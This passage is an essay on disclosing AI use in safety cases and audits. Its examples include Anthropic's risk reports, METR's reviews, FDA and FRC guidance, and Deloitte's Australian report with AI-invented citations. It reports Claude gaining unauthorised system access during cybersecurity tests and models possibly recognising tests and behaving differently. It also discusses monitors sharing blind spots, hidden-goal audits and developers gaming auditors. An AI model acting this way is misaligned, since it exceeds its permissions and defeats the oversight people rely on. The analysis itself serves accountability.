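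Polishing a risk assessment with AI also needs more care, because cutting a few words can change a finding. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the danger that its models help to create novel chemical or biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A chatbot asked to tighten that table might well cut "but with substantial uncertainty".

### Drafting cases and finding flaws in them

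Researchers have been testing language models on most of these jobs, largely in older safety-critical fields. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes AI agents that look up documents and draft assurance cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison that found model-written material "relatively good", but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without human involvement.

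Models can also review safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* prompted several models to check cases against the rules of Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming claims and evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best, and the paper concludes that models can assist reviewers effectively. Both models are now old, and current ones probably do better. But a case can follow the notation perfectly and still rest on a bad test. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that reviewing tools usually focus on structure and help little with evidence.

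A "defeater" is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, such as the possibility that the model recognised the test and behaved differently. The taxonomy describes the first attempts to find defeaters with language models as promising, but says they cover a limited range and depend on human judgement. Since then, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* has used classifiers to check the quality of model-generated objections. A developer could therefore have AI draft an argument, raise objections to it and decide which objections are worth reading. A disclosure that mentioned only "AI-assisted stress-testing" would not reveal that AI had also judged the objections.

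Objections can make a weak case look stronger, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A developer could ask a model for objections, answer 50 feeble ones and report that the argument survived them all. The paper proposes recording the reason for raising each objection, the assumptions behind it and its likely severity. The reason matters most when somebody dismisses the objection, because it lets a reviewer check whether the dismissal was sound. The number of objections is much less informative, since a model can produce as many as anyone wants.

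### What changes from research papers

Credit hardly matters in a safety case, since listing the ways a pump can fail earns no academic reward. If the list is complete, a regulator has no reason to care whether an engineer or a chatbot thought of each failure. The developer is accountable for the whole document either way. The case for disclosure therefore rests almost entirely on trust, and on the argument that the origin of content matters where readers must rely on whoever produced it.

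The developer also has an interest in the conclusion. Researchers want positive results too, but a developer may have spent a great deal on a model that it can't sell until the safety case is finished. This makes the AI's prompt more important. When Alizadeh and colleagues told an agent to look for support for a hypothesis, it usually declared the hypothesis supported, and a model asked to "write the argument that this system is safe" has a similar instruction. A developer could ask a second model to write the best argument that the system is unsafe, and publish both prompts.

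Readers often can't see the evidence. Publishing the tasks in the grid example could help real attackers, and future models might learn the answers from them. Regulators can sometimes see such material in confidence, but other readers have to take most of it on trust.

In a safety case, the AI that produces the evidence may also be the system under assessment, or a closely related one. In the reading study, by contrast, the chatbot that coded the interviews was unconnected to the reading programme.

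### When graders share blind spots

Suppose two AI graders read every transcript in the grid example, and each misses 10% of the attacks that worked. If their misses are independent, they both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of those attacks. But two models trained on similar data may both mistake the same working attack for a harmless bug report.

If two graders each miss a share *p* of the successes and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

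| Correlation between the graders' errors | Successes that both miss | Chance that the second grader misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A less accurate grader can therefore be a better second reader. A person who missed 30% of the successes, independently of the first grader, would bring the joint miss rate down to 3%. The joint rate is higher with the second model, which misses a third as many successes as the person but shares the first model's weaknesses.

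Readers can't tell from "Two models graded every transcript" which row of the table applies. The developer can find out by giving both graders 200 transcripts of successful attacks and counting how many both miss. The count would be about two if the graders are independent and about 11 if their correlation is 0.5. The developer can publish the count in one line.

Published work already uses related models as graders. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. In one set of tests, Anthropic had the model monitor another copy of itself to see whether it would overlook bad behaviour. Anthropic disclosed that these tests relied largely on automatic grading by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. That is better than having Opus 4.6 grade itself, but Anthropic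 also argued in its report that the two models were similar enough in training and capabilities to make dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 very unlikely. Greater similarity strengthens that argument but also makes the models more likely to share blind spots.

METR doubted the resemblance, partly because of changes in training that Anthropic had described to it privately. But its main worry about the tests was that a model can recognise artificial scenarios. If Opus 4.6 behaved well because it could tell it was being tested, an unrelated grader would have found nothing wrong in the transcripts either. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

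### What developers' risk reports disclose

Anthropic's risk reports are much like safety cases. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its assessment of misalignment (harmful behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims, some with several sub-claims. The February edition has an appendix on why Anthropic trusts its automated evaluation and monitoring tools, but its detailed contents list has no heading for AI's part in drafting the report.

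The August report includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude. Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or wrongly redacted what the company knew, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The review took 24 minutes. It opened by disclosing a conflict of interest, "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Finally, it criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the company could have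 described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the section without addressing them further, citing lack of time.

This is a good disclosure by the standards of research papers. Readers know which model did the review, what it could see, how long it took and what it found. They can give the criticisms more weight than the praise, because Anthropic had an incentive to leave them out. It would help to know whether the company ran the review more than once, since a developer could run ten and publish the mildest. The review doesn't replace an outside one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but did not.

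AI also produced evidence for the same report. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with its models. To check for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors had sent. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

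Reading flagged transcripts can show how many alarms were false, but not how many dangerous conversations the scan missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much either. If the scan had missed 1,000 harmful exchanges among the 133 million, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one. Planting known harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many the scan finds would work better. Anthropic could publish that count without publishing the conversations.

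A scan can also miss problems because it wasn't given all the relevant files. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had looked through about 141,000 transcripts, relying on a search by an AI agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

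Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The new scan found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

Some information that readers need is disclosed only when somebody asks. Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan had failed to run on 4% of Opus 4.6's training environments, the simulated tasks in which the model learned by trial and error. Staff had done a basic check that the missing 4% looked no worse than the rest. METR said this check greatly reduced its uncertainty. A sentence about it in the public report would have done the same for other readers.

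### When the evidence is redacted

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August edition. METR had read a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR disclosed in a companion document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

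Without that evidence, a member of the public can't follow METR's whole argument and has to treat the conclusion as a judgement. METR eased this problem with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Developers could do the same for AI use. A developer that can't publish its test tasks can still say that an AI wrote them, which model wrote them and how many an expert rejected.

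Small differences between the private and public versions of a report can matter. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report described the speed-up that AI gave Anthropic's research as large but less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but readers of the public one would not guess how close the estimate was to the threshold.

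Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but also used AI, mostly for data analysis, with free tokens from Anthropic. So Claude presumably helped analyse data about how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research. Claude's involvement matters less for calculations that staff can rerun than for judgements, such as how to read an ambiguous interview, so a reader would want to know which kind of work Claude did.

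### Drug regulators and context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed judging AI evidence by its purpose. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), asks companies to start with the question they want to answer and the AI model's context of use. Mondaq's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence* describes context of use as the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.

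The company then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the decision relies on the AI output relative to other evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives the example of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. If a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without monitoring, both factors are high, so the company has to provide much more detail about the model's training and accuracy. If a laboratory test also informs the decision, the model's influence is lower.

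The same reasoning suggests that the grid table needs the most detail in rows where an AI strongly influences a decision with serious consequences, as when an AI grader is the only reader of the transcripts. If people also grade a random fifth of the transcripts, the AI has less influence, and readers get an estimate of its errors.

Two features of the FDA's approach are harder to apply to frontier AI. First, the draft leaves out AI used for drug discovery, which makes sense because clinical trials test a drug regardless of how it was discovered. No comparable trial tests a list of ways to attack an electricity grid, so a developer should disclose AI's part in writing the list. Second, the FDA's two factors don't measure how closely the AI is related to what it assesses, since a model that predicts side effects isn't related to the drug. For frontier AI, the developer would have to add that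 relationship as a third factor.

### AI-written nuclear licensing documents

The nuclear industry, which has a long history of using safety cases, is arguing about whether AI should write them. The US Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar used Everstar's AI system, Gordian, to turn a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into sections of a licence application for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Input Stories*. An expert then evaluated the document. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft also identified information that a full application would still need.

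Supporters of AI-assisted safety cases point to the weaknesses of traditional documents. Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes these documents as static, slow to produce and poorly connected across engineering disciplines. It predicts that generative AI will make the data easier to trace and keep the safety documents in line with a changing design. By contrast, AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Guerra and Khlaaf, counts the use of generative AI to speed up licensing among several "fast-tracking" initiatives, and assesses their possible effects on nuclear safety and security.

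The two sides partly disagree about what the documents are for. If engineers have already done the analysis and AI only rewrites it in another agency's format, its work is closer to translation than to argument, and comparing the result with the original should catch most errors. But engineers often discover what they have overlooked while writing. If AI writes the first analysis, nobody may have gone through that process, and a regulator couldn't tell from a clean 208-page document. Regulators therefore need to know whether AI converted an existing analysis or produced a new one, which they can't learn from the phrase "AI-assisted drafting."

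Reviewing the output is now the slower part of the work. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* lists a tool for documenting and resolving discrepancies as a near-term priority. If the regulator could read the tool's log, it would be a better disclosure than a general statement about AI use, because it would show what the AI got wrong and who corrected it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the team also plans to have an AI agent check the generated documents against the regulator's guidance, and to develop a scoring scheme that gives Gordian's performance a confidence grade. If the checking agent runs on the same model as Gordian, the grade could be high because the agent misses the same errors Gordian makes. The team could test this by inserting known errors into a draft, such as a wrong pressure limit, and reporting how many the agent finds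 and how many an engineer finds without its help.

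## Disclosure in AI-assisted audits

A safety case lays out its argument so that others can challenge it, but an audit report mostly gives a conclusion. The auditor, who must be independent of the organisation being audited, gathers and weighs evidence, states an opinion and keeps the working papers on file. An investor who reads that a company's accounts give a fair picture hasn't seen the invoices and usually can't ask to see them.

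Readers accept an audit because they trust the auditor's judgement and independence, and AI can weaken either. A model may be worse than an experienced auditor at telling a harmless exception from a warning sign. If the audited company makes the model, the auditor is relying on the company it is supposed to examine.

### AI at each stage of an audit

Suppose an AI developer requires two named people to approve every change to the filters that block misuse of its models. It made 3,000 such changes last year, and an auditor examines whether it followed this rule.

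| Stage | What AI might do | Main role | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Suggest which controls to examine | Idea | Regulator: the suggestions, and what the auditor added or dropped |
| Sampling | Choose which changes to examine | Analysis | Regulator: how the AI chose. Client: only after the fieldwork |
| Gathering evidence | Extract approvals from the logs and transcribe interviews | Data | Client: beforehand, because its records pass through the tool. Regulator: the model and its error rates |
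| Testing | Compare each record with the rule | Analysis | Regulator: the prompts and error rates. Public: whether people read the records too |
| Judgement | Decide whether the exceptions matter | Judgement | Client, regulator and public |
| Drafting | Write the report | Wording, or argument if it adds reasons | Regulator: any reasons or references the AI added |

Scoping matters for the same reason as the list of attacks in a safety case: nobody tests what it leaves out.

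If the auditor picks 60 of the 3,000 changes at random and all have two approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the changes lack them. If AI picks the 60 that look riskiest, that calculation no longer applies, and what the auditor can conclude depends on how well the AI identifies risky changes.

AI can also make the audit better. Suppose 40 of 3,000 changes lacked a second approval. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 55% of the time. A model that read all 3,000 records and caught 90% of the violations would find about 36. Readers who learned that the auditor used such a model should trust the audit more, if the auditor measured the 90% detection rate.

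The public most needs to know about AI's part in the judgement. If the model classifies 36 missing approvals as a clerical problem rather than a sign that staff ignore the rule, readers who see only the audit opinion will assume that an experienced person made that judgement.

### What financial audit already requires

Regulators of financial audit mostly want auditors to document their AI use, not to announce it. In *AI in audit* (2025), Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) expects audit firms to keep central records of how they developed or bought a tool, why they believe it works and when staff should use it. The FRC also expects the file for each audit to record the tool's purpose and version, the data or prompts the team entered, why the tool suited the audit and how the team used the output.

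How much auditors record about an AI tool in the audit file depends partly on what the tool does. They document tools that help them assess risk or obtain evidence. They may not have to document a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, or a tool that writes first drafts of working papers, unless an experienced auditor would need the information to understand the basis for the opinion. A team that uses a language model to research a company and checks every output against the cited sources can also record less. The FRC's approach is therefore partly role-based and partly verification-based, though the FRC uses neither term.

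The FRC illustrates the approach with an invented firm that uses AI to look for fraud in journals, the entries that record a company's transactions. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the values are correct, and realises that similar entries the tool had not flagged may be the odd ones. Someone had recorded the descriptions wrongly. The team discovered this only because the tool showed why it had flagged each entry.

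Two parts of the guidance seem too lenient. A first draft of a working paper can contain the reasons for a conclusion, so it deserves more than the light treatment the guidance gives a chatbot. The FRC also lets a team that runs a tool several times use its professional judgement to decide whether to document every run or only the last. In simulated trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents found significant effects in data that contained none, which shows how misleading a final run can be on its own.

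The FRC has since published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it describes as the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). It also wants audit firms to give details of their AI use to the companies they audit, according to Compliance Week's *U.K. regulator urges auditors to explain AI use in audits*. This would disclose AI use to clients, but not to investors.

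In June 2024, the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2024), adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which covers many kinds of software, not only AI. The PCAOB tells auditors what to consider when they investigate items flagged by an analysis, and requires a procedure with several purposes to achieve each of them. The PCAOB says the aim is to make auditors less likely to issue a report without enough evidence. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the Federal Register.

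One paragraph covers how auditors evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outsiders. Before it took effect, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, complained in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the paragraph was too unclear to apply. The PCAOB later issued a policy statement on implementing it.

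The amendments govern the quality of evidence, and a separate PCAOB standard requires auditors to document their work well enough for an experienced outsider to understand it. Neither requires auditors to tell investors that they used AI. This is reasonable as long as competent inspectors read some of the files, because they can check the work on the public's behalf.

The FRC does disclose its own AI use to the public. In a notice on the web version of its guidance, it tells readers that AI converted the text from a PDF, that nobody checked the result, and that they should rely on the original.

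### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pauses in their payments. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policies. Its June 2025 statement, published as DEWR's *Statement of Assurance*, describes the work as advisory and gives no opinion under Australian auditing standards. Even so, the department called it an independent assurance review, and readers had much the same reasons to trust it as to trust an audit.

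Deloitte's staff used AI for two things. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Shortly before issuing the report, the staff also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte called these "publishing related tasks". DEWR's staff seem to have viewed the footnotes the same way. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the final report, they sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, mostly broken links.

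In August Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, pointed out many errors in the report. It cited two works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist. It also attributed two sentences to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on automated welfare debts, but a journalist found neither the sentences nor the cited paragraphs in the court's orders. DEWR (2025) then checked each reference. Many were accurate, but one named a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", apparently a blend of a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

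On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that generative AI had caused errors in the citations, and that DEWR knew this. But letters released by DEWR (2025) show that Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, objected within a week that nobody had told DEWR AI had caused the errors. Deloitte had also acknowledged that its staff broke an internal policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total. Deloitte had done so by early October, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing.

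DEWR put a corrected report online on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed an AI tool, but only for the code analysis, which DEWR had agreed to and nobody had complained about. In its covering letter, Deloitte mentioned the corrected citations but not that AI had helped produce the errors.

This misled at least one careful reader. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) quoted Rudge as concluding that the recommendations could not be trusted because "the core analysis was done by an AI". The letters attribute the false citations to the last-minute formatting and identify no error in the code analysis. If Deloitte had disclosed the two uses separately, Rudge would have known which part of the report to doubt.

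Deloitte's assurances about checking were no more useful. In its September letter, Deloitte said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October its Australian chief executive apologised and admitted in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A general statement that people had reviewed the output did not reveal this. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the corrected report needed further corrections, and a third version replaced it in February 2026.

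### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte maintained throughout, including in its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), that its corrections of the errors "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations, and DEWR repeated this claim to journalists. Whether the claim is true depends on what each conclusion was based on.

Some findings concerned defects in the IT system that nobody had detected, among other things about the system. These findings rested on the code, the department's documents and interviews with staff, so a false reference to a law book is not direct evidence against them. But readers can't confirm them, because the footnotes cite interview records and documents "held on file". Outsiders found errors in the part of the report they could check, which gives them some reason to doubt how carefully the rest was done.

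Legal claims depended more on the references. According to the invented quotation, a decision-maker must have evidence that a debt is owed. That may be good law, but an invented quotation gives readers no reason to believe it, and anything that relied on the quotation needs another source.

Deloitte looked for other sources, but its choices weaken its defence. According to DEWR's list of references, Deloitte replaced a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams on choice and responsibility in social security with a real article by Adams on the structure of the information commissioner's office. If a claim still stands when its source is replaced by one on another subject, the first source was not supporting it. Deloitte can argue that its conclusions never depended on the references, but then the original report presented readers with research it had not relied on. If the references did support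 the conclusions, removing them must have weakened some.

The recommendations are judgements, and readers accept them largely because they think the assessor is competent and careful. The false references damage that belief, even if no recommendation depended on them. Rudge later took a milder view of the report. *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* records Rudge's reluctance to call all of it illegitimate, because its conclusions agree with other evidence, such as the finding by Australia's ombudsman that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful. This agreement is a good reason to believe the conclusions, but it doesn't show that Deloitte's review added anything to what people already knew.

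Deloitte also tested its own defence, in a review that the firm called independent but that its chief risk officer directed. An outside assessor could have removed the false references and reported what support remained for each finding.

### Telling the client

The Australian government responded by requiring disclosure to the client. Under new templates from the Department of Finance, an agency that hires consultants either forbids AI or asks them which systems they will use, how and to what extent. Consultants who are allowed to use AI must use only the approved systems, check the output and keep detailed records. The Oberon Review reports that the government also plans to make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

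Declaring planned AI use would not have caught Deloitte's citations, because staff apparently used AI for them only at the end. The rules limiting use to approved systems and requiring records would have been more useful.

A later case shows that disclosure alone does not prevent errors. In 2025 Deloitte wrote a cost-benefit analysis of merging three universities in Western Australia, and stated in it that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The report still contained invented references, which critics noticed in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in the appendix, where two costs that add up to A$659 million appeared as A$399 million. The state government wants its A$166,000 back, though it has been told that the errors do not change the modelling or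 the findings.

That defence is easier to test than the one in the federal case. If the model used the wrong total, it understated the cost of that merger by A$260 million. If it added the two costs itself, the appendix contains only a copying error. The spreadsheet would show which happened, so the state could ask for it as well as the refund.

### Outside auditors for AI developers

Audits of AI developers will soon raise the same questions with more at stake. According to a Reuters report of December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards they will be audited against are settled.

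The standards cover the companies' controls rather than the auditors' methods. The FRC and PCAOB rules apply to audits of financial statements, and no published standard yet appears to cover how auditors of AI developers may use AI.

Such a standard would have to deal with a problem that financial auditors rarely face. The makers of the strongest models are among the six companies, so an auditor who wants a capable model will often have to use one from the audited company or a competitor. Using the audited company's model risks shared blind spots, and the company might learn from the prompts what the auditor is looking for. Using a competitor's model means sending the audited company's secrets to that competitor. An auditor can avoid both problems by running a weaker model on its own computers, but may then miss more. METR used free tokens from Anthropic when it assessed Anthropic's research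 speed, and readers could allow for that because they knew about it.

The public should learn who made the auditor's AI, who paid for it and whether the audited company could see the prompts, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

### How reliable automated auditors are

Some developers already use AI agents to investigate other models, but these agents can miss problems. In July 2025 Anthropic reported testing an agent on a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single investigation identified the problem 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Today's agents are presumably better, but an audit that finds nothing can still be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

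| Chance that the agent finds a real hidden goal | Remaining chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The table assumes that the agent never reports a goal that isn't there. "Our agent found nothing" would be true in every row, so an audit report needs to give the agent's detection rate, measured on models with known faults, along with the result.

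The AI auditor in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues also let slanted analyses through. Anthropic's scan for cybersecurity incidents missed one because the agent never received the transcripts that contained it. No measure of the agent's accuracy would have revealed the missing transcripts, so auditors should also report which records the AI did not see and how they know.

### How much the public should see

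Auditors have good reasons not to publish everything about their AI use. An audit file contains the client's secrets, and Compliance Week reports that companies already worry about how auditors' tools use and store their data. Publishing a prompt about a specific unpatched weakness would reveal it. Keeping records also takes time, and the FRC warns that documenting too much can divert staff from work that would improve the audit.

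A more serious worry is that a developer that knew the auditor's model and prompt could game the audit by running them on its own records first. If it then corrected the faults they found, the audit would have done some good early. But it could also reword its records until the model passed them, without changing what its staff did. Auditors can reduce this risk by withholding the prompts until the fieldwork ends and changing them for the next audit. They can also have people read a random selection of records, since a developer can't test its records on those readers in advance.

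These objections count against publishing prompts, logs and samples. They don't count against telling the public what role AI played, who made it and how often it erred. In the filter example, the auditor could publish this much:

> A model from a company other than the one audited read all 3,000 approval records. Staff read a random sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers. The model missed four of the 50 records that we altered to break the rule. Two partners decided which exceptions mattered.

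Financial auditors can make even this disclosure only in the audit file, because inspectors may read it there. Nobody yet inspects the files of AI developers' auditors in the same way, so for now these auditors have more reason to include the disclosure in the published report.
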